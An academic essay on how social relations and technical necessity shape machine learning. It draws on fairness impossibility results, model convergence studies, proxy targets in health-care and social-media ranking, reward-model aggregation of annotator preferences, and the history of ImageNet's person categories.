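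Better engineering could make both numbers smaller, but it couldn't make them equal without upsetting something else. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved this for scores. Let p be a group's base rate, meaning the fraction who would stay. Let a be the average score of its stayers and b the average score of its leavers. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score must equal p, so

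p = pa + (1 − p)b, which is the same as p(1 − a) = (1 − p)b.

For the first group p is 0.6, which gives b = 1.5(1 − a). For the second group p is 0.4, which gives b = 0.67(1 − a). If error rates are equal, a and b are the same in both groups, so both equations hold only when a = 1 and b = 0. Every stayer would then have to score 1 and every leaver 0, which is perfect prediction. Without perfect prediction, a and b can be the same in both groups only if the base rates are equal.

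No employer, union or government can change this result. It is a clear example of technical necessity, but it forces a choice between standards without determining which one to use. The company has a reason to want calibration, because it relies on the scores to estimate turnover. An applicant who would have stayed has more reason to care how often the model rejects such applicants. Which standard is chosen may well depend on who takes part in the decision.

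Calibration is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) describes a hypothetical lender in a country where black and white applicants from the same zip code default at similar rates, but black applicants tend to live in zip codes with more defaults. If the lender scores people by zip code alone, the scores are calibrated for both races, but reliable borrowers in high-default zip codes look risky.

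Social conditions also shape the base rates. If people from the far side of town leave because the last bus goes at nine, a city council could bring the two groups' rates closer together by running a later bus, which would reduce the conflict between the standards. An engineer who takes the records as given doesn't have that option.

### Do rival laboratories converge?

A determinist can accept all of this and still regard it as variation around a fixed design. Barnett and colleagues' argument implies that rival developers will settle on the same training objectives regardless of who owns the developers, and for pre-training they have. Meta, which makes its money from advertising, developed the Llama models. A non-profit institute in Seattle developed OLMo, and the Chinese online retailer Alibaba developed Qwen. These organisations have different owners and purposes and operate under different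 laws, but all three pre-trained their models to predict text.

Models also seem to become more alike internally. A model turns each picture or sentence into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Researchers can compare two models by finding the nearest neighbours of each item in a sample and counting how many neighbours the models share. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues found that as vision models and language models get larger, they measure the distances between items in increasingly similar ways. They suggested that models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If so, reality would determine much of what a model learns, whoever trains it.

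Later researchers have disputed how far models converge. Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for chance similarity and concluded that models agree only on which items are close neighbours, not on their overall arrangement. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction itself may have removed the wider agreement, so the question is still open. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained versions of 14 models, with random weights, were more alike (0.864 on a common similarity measure) than the trained versions (0.612). On that measure, much of the similarity comes from the models' shared architecture. But *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) found, using another measure, almost no similarity between untrained models.

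Even complete convergence of this kind would leave the choice of objective open, as Sutton's lesson about computing power does. Two companies that agree about which workers resemble each other could still disagree about which ones to hire.

### Similar answers and similar mistakes

Convergence is easier to see in what models write. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 language models, 50 times each. They used a program to score how similar the answers were in meaning, where a score near 1 means nearly the same. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and one from OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

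*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objected that these numbers need a better comparison. Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated requests as a reference, and those answers are bound to look different. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20 and 32 percent of these pairs still scored above 0.8, so a high score often shows only that two texts answer the same question. The pairs in the original study passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so the effect is real, but its size is uncertain.

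Schaeffer and colleagues also disputed the study's best-known example. Jiang and colleagues had reported that metaphors about time fell into two groups, comparing it to either a river or a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for such metaphors, they found one dominant comparison, a river, in 80.5 percent of the answers, and many rarer ones, including a weaver in 13.6 percent. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so most other topics would have made a weaker example. Neither team measured how often people would choose a river. If four people in five did, the models would be copying a habit of speech, and the result would not need an explanation involving the laboratories.

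Models make similar mistakes too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected from random picks. Sharing a developer raised agreement by only about 2 percentage points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5. A determinist would expect accuracy to matter more than the developer, as it did here. But on another leaderboard, with 349 models, the developer mattered more. Sharing one raised agreement by about 7 points, compared with about 1 for accuracy.

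Black and colleagues had hoped that multiplicity would protect applicants, because if one company's model rejected them, they could try another company. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen language model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked people independently and at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent. However, 20 firms with perfect judgement and the same vacancy would all pick the same quarter and exclude 75 percent, so exclusion alone doesn't show that the models share a mistake.

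Jo (2026) argues in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the choice of comparison affects nearly all of this evidence. Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of questions. Now suppose that 800 of 1,000 questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and that each model guesses on the other 200. Both are still 90 percent accurate, but they now agree on 90 percent of questions, although neither has learned anything from the other. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 on 568 questions. Some of this correlation must likewise come from the questions themselves, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

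### Necessity, shared data or imitation

Technical necessity could make models similar, but developers also use much of the same data. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025) lists models from five developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, that were all trained on parts of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Developers may also copy each other by adopting published methods or training on text generated by a rival's model. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data and machine-generated text as possible causes but do not choose between them.

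*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) looked for the stage of training at which the sameness begins. It gave base models, which have been through pre-training only, the start of a sentence to complete. When the opening was plain, the metaphors for time varied. When it imitated a helpful assistant, Llama compared time to a river in 87 percent of completions, while OLMo and Qwen compared it to a thief in 85 and 76 percent. All three most often compared language to a bridge and doubt to a shadow. These preferences existed before any annotator had compared two answers, so post-training can't be their only source.

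Fortier and colleagues also tried to change Llama's preferences through post-training. They added one unlikely metaphor for each topic, such as time as a sandwich, to about a thousand training examples. The model still preferred the metaphor of time as a river. But when they repeated an implausible metaphor for time, the model learned it from five to seven copies. The team did not examine the pre-training text, and it tested this method on only five topics and one model. Still, the preference is hardly inevitable if a developer can change it with so few examples.

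A better test would separate the three explanations for why models resemble each other: necessity, shared data and imitation. Researchers could collect text from two societies that had little contact, remove anything a machine wrote, and train models of increasing size on each collection. If necessity is responsible, models from the two collections should become more alike as they improve, whereas shared data should make models much more similar within each collection than across the two. To test for imitation, researchers could put the machine-written text back and measure how much more alike the models become.

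Splitting one dataset in half would not be enough, because both halves would come from the same society. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* acknowledges that completely independent data cannot be obtained at the scale of today's largest models, so the test would have to use smaller ones. The test would explain only why models learn similar things. To find out why developers choose similar objectives, researchers would have to train models on several objectives at equal cost and measure how much worse the unpopular objectives perform.

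### Where the room is

Efficiency probably explains most of the choice of pre-training objective. The model learns to predict each word in a text from the words before it, so the text itself supplies the correct answers, and developers can make trillions of training examples without paying anyone to label them. An advertising company, a non-profit and a Chinese retailer all chose this objective. Imitation may have contributed, much as Soviet factories copied Western machines, but nothing here suggests that a different owner would have chosen differently. A social relation that all three developers share could still have influenced the choice. Predicting text is cheap partly because developers can collect other people's writing from the web at little cost, and comparing developers that all do this can't show what they would have chosen if they couldn't.

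Determinism explains least about the choice of what to predict, because nobody can calculate accuracy before deciding what counts as a correct answer. A model that predicts resignations with 90 percent accuracy is not better or worse than one that predicts injuries with 85 percent accuracy. Black and colleagues place this choice outside the scope of their work, and Laufer and colleagues also take the target as given, so their measurements leave out a source of variation that may be larger than the ones they include. Competition can push companies towards the same target, but it does so through what buyers will pay for, which for hiring software means what employers will pay for.

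**Post-training** leaves an intermediate amount of choice. Fortier and colleagues found that answers were already very similar after its first stage, in which a model learns from example answers, and that later stages made them only slightly more similar. Pre-training thus supplies many of the defaults. But a handful of examples can replace some of them, and Schaeffer and colleagues made answers more varied just by changing the prompt. When rival chatbots give the same answer to an open-ended question, this is better evidence that their developers had no reason to make them differ than that they were unable to. A model's choice of metaphor is easy to change because no customer or government objects to it, but they may object to changes in its political leanings.

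## What the choice of an objective carries

Efficiency constrains developers least when they choose what to predict. Outsiders rarely see this choice being made, because a finished product shows only the target its designers chose. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe one such decision from the inside. One of them worked for six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a large American e-commerce and media company and conducted more than 50 interviews with its staff.

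### From "quality" to a credit score

The company owned a firm that Passi and Barocas call CarCorp. CarCorp collected details from people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and sold these details, known as leads, to car dealers. A project manager wanted to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep buying them. The team revised this aim several times to turn it into something a model could predict.

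| Version of the aim | What the model would predict | Why the team moved on |
|---|---|---|
| Better leads | Nothing yet | Staff disagreed about what "quality" meant |
| Leads that a dealer would finance | Each dealer's decision about each person | Few dealers shared their decisions |
| Leads with high credit scores | The range a person's score falls in | Different suppliers used overlapping ranges |
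| Leads with scores above 500 | Whether the score is above or below 500 | The predictions were barely better than a coin flip |

The threshold of 500 came from market research and word of mouth, which suggested that people above it were much more likely to get a loan. It made the data scientist's job easier by leaving only two classes to tell apart. But CarCorp knew many people's scores only as "476 to 525", so those people could have been in either class. The team tried free tax statistics, decided against buying commercial data that it couldn't test before paying, and eventually gave up.

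These versions would have treated borrowers differently. If the model had matched people to dealers, almost everyone would have gone to some dealer. With the threshold, someone with a score of 490 would have gone to none, even if dealers had lent to such people before. But matching would have repeated any prejudice in the dealers' past decisions, while the threshold might have made them consider people they used to overlook. Passi and Barocas don't say which is fairer. They found that the team never explicitly debated ethics, and that business needs, the available data and the cost of getting more influenced the result much more.

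The case is useful because we know the team would have preferred to predict dealers' decisions. CarCorp lacked data on those decisions because dealers were its paying customers and gained little from reporting whom they had approved. The threshold is therefore partly a result of CarCorp's relation to the dealers. The law also had an effect, because it barred CarCorp from obtaining exact credit scores without each person's consent. With exact scores, the team would have had no overlapping ranges to reconcile.

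It is harder to show that the project as a whole reflected who was paying for it. Every definition of a good lead that Passi and Barocas report describes one that is good for a dealer. None mentions interest rates, though borrowers might have preferred a model that found them the lowest rate. A borrowers' association would probably have started with a different goal, but the study includes no such association to compare with CarCorp.

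### Cost in place of need

CarCorp never used its model, but a similar substitution in American health care affected a great many people. Hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complicated illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. The programmes are expensive, so commercial software helps choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used products, using data from 2013 to 2015. The course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)* (Stoyanovich and Wood) reprints the paper in full.

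The team had records for 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. Each year, the software gave every patient a risk score. It automatically put forward the top 3 percent for the programme and prompted doctors to consider anyone above the 55th percentile.

Black patients at the score that led to automatic selection had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. The software did not use race as an input, but it predicted how much a patient's care would cost the following year rather than how much care the patient needed.

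The algorithm predicted costs well. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But among people with the same number of chronic illnesses, Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients' care cost $1,801 less per year. All of these patients had insurance, but earlier research suggested other reasons for the difference, including transport, work and childcare, discrimination by doctors, and Black patients' lower trust in the health system.

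An accurate prediction of cost can put patients in the wrong order. Suppose spending equals need in one group and is 0.6 times need in another. Ann, in the first group, has a need of 6 and costs 6. Ben, in the second, has a need of 9 and costs 0.6 × 9 = 5.4. A model that predicts cost perfectly ranks Ann above Ben, although Ben is much sicker. Ben would have to be 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67, times as sick as Ann to get the same score.

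Better training can't fix this, because the model makes no error by the objective it was trained on. Hiding which group people belong to doesn't help either. Given that Ann cost 6 last year and Ben cost 5.4, the model can predict the same again without any other information about them.

Changing the target helps. If the model predicts a mixture with weight w on need and 1 − w on cost, Ann's score is still 6, but Ben's is 5.4 + 3.6w. Ben ranks higher once w is greater than one sixth. Some unfairness remains unless w is 1, because another patient from Ben's group with Ann's need of 6 would score below her.

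Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of removing the bias in two ways. First, they simulated replacing White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The increase shows how large the gap was, but the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, and a model would have to predict those.

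Then they trained new models on the hospital's data, changing only the target. The results are for the 3 percent of patients with the highest scores.

| Target | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

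Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients. The health model was worse at finding expensive patients and better at finding sick ones, so which model is more accurate depends on what the programme is for. Even the health model may underestimate some people's needs, because it counts diagnoses, and patients who can't get to a doctor are less likely to have one.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country and found the same bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Working with the researchers, the company tried a target that combined health and cost, and the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

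### Was the cost target just a mistake?

The manufacturer confirmed the problem and helped to fix it, which a company that benefited from underestimating Black patients' needs would probably not have done. Somebody seems to have chosen a poor proxy without realising what it would do. If so, one could reasonably object that calling the target a social trace adds nothing to calling it a mistake.

But the same feature can be both a mistake, which depends on what the designers knew and intended, and a causal trace, which depends on why the design turned out as it did. To find out whether this one was both, we can ask why cost was the available proxy and who was in a position to notice that it was a bad one.

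Cost data were available because American insurers pay for treatment claim by claim. An operation leaves a record with a price on it, but even a serious illness leaves no record if the patient stays at home because the clinic is too far away. Buyers also had a reason to want costs predicted, since the programmes were partly meant to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues call the manufacturer's choice reasonable for this reason.

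The bias therefore depended on two social relations. The way insurers pay for care helps to explain why the software predicted cost, and racial inequality explains why cost was lower for equally ill Black patients. Cost would have been a fairly harmless proxy if spending had matched need in every group, and unequal spending would have mattered much less if the software had predicted illness directly.

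Non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies also built similar models that predicted cost, so the evidence doesn't support the simpler explanation that designers chose cost for profit. These groups all worked within the same payment system, so a better comparison would be countries where hospitals don't bill for each treatment. If planners there also chose cost, the payment system would be a weaker explanation.

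The buyers' most obvious check, comparing predicted costs with actual costs, would have reassured them because the two matched well for both races. The Society of Actuaries also evaluated ten of the most widely used products by how well they predicted cost. A patient who missed out could hardly have known that a healthier person had got a place.

Doctors could overrule the software, but they did little to correct it. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2 percent were Black. Choosing at random among people with similar scores would have given 18.3 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of score would have given 26.9 percent.

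*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that the data scientists, compliance staff and clinicians may each have lacked the knowledge to spot the problem. That is plausible, but according to Obermeyer and colleagues, researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs. The people who knew this apparently didn't choose the target or test the product.

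Following general advice to test a proxy might not have exposed the problem. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) recommends checking whether a target also predicts related outcomes. Cost would probably have passed that check, because the 3 percent of patients with the highest predicted costs had 10.5 percent of all active chronic conditions, about three and a half times their share of the population. The problem appears only when someone compares groups, and a company is more likely to do that if the groups, their doctors or a regulator can demand it.

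If the software had underestimated everyone's costs by a quarter, its buyers would have found out when the bills arrived. This suggests a broader test of the objection. If bad proxies are only oversights, they should harm the software's buyers about as often as they harm other people, and last about as long in both cases. If social relations matter, the errors that last for years should mostly harm people who neither choose the software nor pay for it. The health case fits the second prediction, but published cases are a poor sample because researchers look for harm to disadvantaged groups.

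### Ranking by engagement

On social media, a proxy may fail the users themselves. A platform has to choose which of thousands of posts to show someone first. Ideally it would choose the ones the person values, but it can more easily observe *engagement*, meaning actions such as liking, replying or lingering. In April 2023, for example, the algorithm of Twitter (now X) predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet.

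A typical ranking system multiplies the predicted probability of each action by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a like counts for 1 point and a reply for 10. A holiday photo with a 20 percent chance of a like and a 0.5 percent chance of a reply scores 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. An insulting post about politics with a 5 percent chance of a like and a 4 percent chance of a reply scores 0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45, so it ranks above the photo. If replies also counted for 1 point, the photo would score 0.205 and the insulting post 0.09, and the photo would rank first. The predictions are the same in both cases, so the change in order comes entirely from the weights.

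In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested what this kind of ranking did on Twitter. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each user, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked each user about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

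The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets ordinarily vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each, and reading them made people feel worse about those opponents. Users preferred the algorithm's choices overall by only 0.06 standard deviations, and they liked its political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18. The recent tweets used for comparison came from accounts the same users followed, so users' choice of accounts can't explain the differences.

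Milli and colleagues then ranked about 20 tweets for each person by whether that person had said they wanted more like them. This reduced anger and partisanship, but mostly by removing tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. So asking people what they want isn't a neutral way to fix the objective either. When the team broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell and people didn't see more tweets from their own side. That worked because the researchers had added their own judgement about what a good ranking should do.

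The long-term effects of engagement ranking on people are less clear. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general, and the study measured their reactions to single tweets. A separate experiment on Facebook and Instagram found no significant effect on political hostility over periods of up to three months.

Farrell and Fourcade (2023) argue in *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* that business priorities determine a platform's objective. Social media companies seek engagement because people who keep scrolling see more paid content, while Amazon cares more about getting people to buy things. This is plausible, but a shop and a social network do different jobs, so their objectives would probably differ under any owner.

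There is also a technical explanation. Users produce clicks constantly and at no extra cost, whereas platforms rarely know what people would say they want. But a platform could survey a sample of its users and train a model to predict everyone else's answers, and researchers have developed methods that use such answers in ranking. Twitter's internal tests had shown that engagement ranking made people spend more time on the platform, which is a good commercial reason to keep it. One could test the two explanations by checking whether a platform's weights changed after it replaced advertising with subscriptions.

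### One score for people who disagree

Chatbot developers do ask people what they prefer, but they usually combine the answers into a single score. The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each answer has a score, r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the reward model gives responses A and B equal scores, the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 50 percent. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is 73 percent, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model until its scores make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible.

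Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers to a question about assisted dying. Sixty prefer A and forty prefer B. The best-fitting difference in scores is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The difference would be the same if all 100 were nearly indifferent and each had a 60 percent chance of picking A. The same difference in scores can therefore result from a mild preference that everyone shares or from a firm disagreement between two groups.

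The disagreement then gets even harder to see. A chatbot trained only to maximise the score will always give answer A. Developers usually add a penalty, of strength β, for moving too far from the original model. If the original model gave A and B equally often, the trained model will give A a fraction 1 / (1 + e^(−0.41/β)) of the time. When β is 1, this is 60 percent, the same as the annotators' split. When β is 0.1, it is 98 percent. So a technical setting can produce near unanimity in the chatbot's answers even though the annotators are still split 60–40.

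It also matters whether the same people are always in the minority. Suppose 100 annotators split 60–40 on each of 100 questions. Everyone can get the answer they prefer on about 60 questions if the minority is a different 40 people each time, but if it is always the same 40, those people never do. The comparisons look identical in both cases once developers remove the annotators' names, yet in the second case the chatbot never reflects the views of a permanent minority, such as a religious group.

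Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Suppose the majority and the minority would rate three answers from 0 to 10 as follows.

| Answer | Majority (60 people) | Minority (40 people) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Almost everyone would be happy with C, but the majority slightly prefers A. A therefore beats C by 60 to 40. It also beats B by the same margin, so the reward model gives A the highest score. A different set of annotators could reverse the result, and if annotators like answers that flatter them, flattering answers will score higher.

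Developers can design objectives that keep the disagreement among annotators. For example, they can record which group each annotator belongs to, train a separate reward model for each group, and choose the answer whose lowest group score is highest. With the ratings in the table, this rule selects C, which gets at least 9 from everyone, while A and B each get 0 from somebody.

Real comparisons make this harder, because they determine only the differences between scores. If we add 5 to all the minority's scores, the model predicts the same choices, but the minority may no longer appear to be the worse-off group. Developers can deal with this by measuring every score against the same reference answer, though someone has to choose the reference. Groups whose members choose more consistently also have larger differences between their scores, and may count for more than they should.

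Another approach is to predict the split and have the chatbot report that people disagree, or describe both positions. This suits a question about assisted dying but doesn't help when the chatbot has to either carry out a request or refuse it. Developers could also give each user the answer that similar people prefer, but the Twitter experiment suggests this is risky, since ranking by individual preferences mostly removed the other side.

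None of these methods settles the matter, and a distinction in *Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) explains why. Sometimes a standard exists and the system has yet to learn it, and sometimes people have not agreed on any standard. More data can help with the first problem, but Dobbe and colleagues argue that the second requires deliberation among people with different interests and unequal power. Using a single score means treating every disagreement as if the system only had to learn an existing standard.

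Statisticians devised the Bradley–Terry formula in the 1950s for comparisons of all sorts, and a trade union's chatbot could use it too, so the formula itself doesn't reflect corporate power. The decision to combine everyone's preferences, when the developer could have kept them separate, is more likely to reflect it. A company that sells one chatbot to millions of customers has an obvious reason to want a single score, while a religious school or a union training a model for its own members might never face the disagreement. Testing this would require comparing how developers with different customers handled similar disagreements.

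### What influential papers say they value

Engineers rarely choose such methods from scratch. They learn from published research what counts as a good result. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied 100 highly cited papers from the leading conferences NeurIPS and ICML, published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They went through more than 3,500 sentences and noted every quality the papers presented as desirable, arriving at 59 values.

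Performance appeared in 96 percent of the papers, generalisation (working well on new data or tasks) in 89 percent and efficiency in 84 percent. None mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Only 15 percent explained how the research met a need in society, and 98 percent mentioned no possible negative effects.

Birhane and colleagues point out that the technical papers they studied consistently measured performance as average accuracy, with every example counting equally. Suppose 90 percent of a test set comes from one group of people and 10 percent from another. Raising accuracy by 2 points for the larger group adds 1.8 points to the average, while raising it by 15 points for the smaller group adds only 1.5. A researcher who wants the highest average therefore has reason to work on the larger group.

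Defining "efficiency" involves a similar choice. It could mean making a model cheap enough for a small clinic to run, but the papers usually presented it as a way to train larger models or use more data. Only 15 percent of the papers that valued efficiency valued low resource requirements. Birhane and colleagues conclude that the field defines its main values in ways that centralise power. They also found that the share of papers with corporate authors or funding rose from 45 percent in the earlier years to 79 percent in the later ones.

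These findings are good evidence of what influential researchers thought would impress their colleagues, but weaker evidence that companies caused them to think so. University researchers with no corporate funding also want accurate methods. If corporate money shaped the values, papers with and without it should differ, or the values should have shifted as it became more common. The published percentages for each value combine the earlier and later papers, so they can't show such a shift. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends this kind of analysis to other parts of computer science, but leaves the connection with funding to future work.

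The sample is also old, and it includes only papers that became famous. NeurIPS has since required authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, so newer papers probably mention harms more often. The annotators agreed only moderately on which values each paper contained, but agreed well on which were most common overall.

Jin, Vincent and Hamarneh (2025), in *AI for Just Work*, build on this study to argue, without new measurements, that AI research has become a monoculture whose main aims are to replace people and raise productivity. Research on medical images seems less uniform. Baxter and Germani (2026), in *Foundational values for foundation models*, examined how researchers in that field justify using foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to particular tasks. They found detailed justifications both for using and for avoiding them. Researchers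 in one field can evidently appeal to values to defend opposite technical decisions, so shared professional norms don't dictate every choice.

The norms may have a stronger effect on what researchers test their models on. Birhane and colleagues found that researchers kept using the same datasets for years or even decades, and rarely criticised them. Someone who claims an improvement has to show it on the dataset that earlier researchers used. If a small team chose the dataset's examples and labels long ago, later researchers compete to reproduce that team's judgements, whatever their own values.

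## What datasets carry

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs that researchers kept using for years. A small university team released it in 2009, and it became the standard test for programs that recognise objects. Social relations can enter a dataset like this when people choose its categories, decide what to leave out, or pay others to label the photographs.

### How ImageNet got its categories

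Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2020) tell the story of the project in *Lines of Sight*. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li joined Princeton University in 2007 and met the linguist Christiane Fellbaum, who introduced her to WordNet, a database of English that the psychologist George Miller developed in the 1980s. WordNet groups words with the same meaning and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that "chair" comes under "seat" and "seat" under "furniture". Fellbaum's team had wanted to find a picture for every word, but the job was too big. Li took it on, although senior colleagues advised against it and her applications for federal funding failed.

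*Towards Fairer Datasets* (Yang, Qinami and colleagues, including Li, 2019) describes the procedure's three steps. The ImageNet team took its categories from WordNet's nouns and typed each one into several image search engines. Only about a tenth of the results were right, so the team paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to check them. Each worker saw one category, its definition and a set of candidate pictures, and clicked on the ones that matched. The team kept a picture if enough workers agreed.

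Workers could reject a picture of a supposed debtor, but they had no way to object that debt isn't visible in a photograph. The team required more agreement for categories that were hard to judge, which left some of those categories with few or no pictures, but many still passed.

To show that the categories reflect a social relation, we would need to know what the team would have used in other circumstances. Hanna and colleagues stress that AI could have taken a different course. This counts against determinism, but Li learned about WordNet because she happened to work at the same university as Fellbaum, and an accident like that isn't much of a social relation. Lack of money is a better candidate, since a team without a large grant had good reason to use an existing vocabulary, pictures from the web and cheap online labour. But Yang and colleagues list several other datasets whose makers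 relied on WordNet or on pictures from the web. If some of those teams had plenty of money, Li's lack of it doesn't explain much.

There is also a technical explanation. According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), people who create datasets often follow an intuitive sense of what their field finds technically difficult. This may explain why the 1,000 categories the ImageNet team selected for its annual competition were a skewed sample of the full set. It doesn't explain why ImageNet had a category for debtors, which came from the plan to illustrate as many nouns as possible.

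### The "person" categories

*Excavating AI* (2019), by the media scholar Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen, is the best-known criticism of ImageNet. They went through the dataset's roughly 2,800 categories of people. Many were occupations or hobbies, but others were insults or racial slurs. A child in sunglasses appeared under "failure, loser", and a pregnant woman asleep on a plane under "snob". Assistant professors and associate professors had separate categories, although a promotion doesn't change how someone looks. Crawford and Paglen concluded that every level of a training set is political and that there is no neutral position from which to build one.

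The insults plainly express values, though it is less obvious whose. Yang and colleagues report that in 2009 the team removed every category whose WordNet definition labelled it offensive, derogatory, pejorative or a slur. Many insults survived because their definitions often lacked such a label, but the team evidently didn't want them. ImageNet took the slurs from WordNet, which includes them because English speakers used them, partly as a result of a long history of racial domination. Their presence in ImageNet is therefore an effect of relations in the wider society and has little to do with relations inside Li's laboratory.

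Crawford and Paglen also trained a model on only the "person" categories and let people upload pictures of themselves to a website, ImageNet Roulette. According to Hanna and colleagues, the site labelled one journalist with an ethnic slur. The website showed that a model could learn these labels, but not that models in ordinary use had learned them. The ImageNet competition, which produced the dataset's most famous results, used only three categories of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player.

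Lyons (2020), in *Excavating "Excavating AI"*, disputes Crawford and Paglen's reading of another dataset, JAFFE, which contains photographs of Japanese women making facial expressions. Crawford and Paglen wrote that JAFFE was meant to help machines recognise emotions, and that it assumed a fixed link between a woman's expression and her true feelings. Lyons, who helped to make JAFFE, replies that the team took the photographs in 1996 to test a theory of how people perceive faces. The team described the expressions as posed and trained no model on the photographs in its original study. Lyons and other researchers used them for training only later. Lyons adds that Crawford and Paglen exhibited the photographs without the women's consent, and in *"Excavating AI" Re-excavated* (2021) accuses them of attacking a straw man.

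Lyons has an obvious stake in this, but is also in a good position to know why the team made JAFFE. Lyons doesn't dispute what Crawford and Paglen found in ImageNet, but the disagreement over JAFFE exposes a weakness in their method. Reading a dataset closely can establish what is in it, but finding out why it is there requires documents or interviews with the people who made it.

### Cleaning up ImageNet

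Yang and colleagues asked 12 graduate students to flag any of ImageNet's 2,832 categories of people that might cause offence, and the students flagged 1,593. The team judged that only 158 of the other 1,239 described something visible in a picture, and it kept only those categories of people in the version of ImageNet it released in 2021. When the team first announced that it would delete hundreds of thousands of pictures, Crawford and Paglen welcomed this as a first step but doubted that "technical de-biasing" would go deep enough (The Art Newspaper, 2019).

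In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) examined the dataset after some of its categories had been deleted. The remaining categories included "friend" and "stranger", which describe a person's relation to somebody outside the picture. All the pictures under "rapper" were of Black men. More than 25,000 pictures from the deleted categories were still in the dataset under other labels.

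Few people seem to have used the cleaned version. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 models in a popular online library, all trained on some version of the full ImageNet. Twenty dated from after the clean-up, but only one of the 65 used the cleaned version. Thirty-two used Google's copy of the old version, with two categories added.

In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) compare popular datasets to the fruit fly, which biologists study partly because it is easy to obtain and handle. They argue that once researchers use a dataset routinely, they forget the decisions behind it and treat it as neutral. They propose to recover those decisions by studying how a dataset's creators justified and made it, how it gained authority, and how researchers work with data today.

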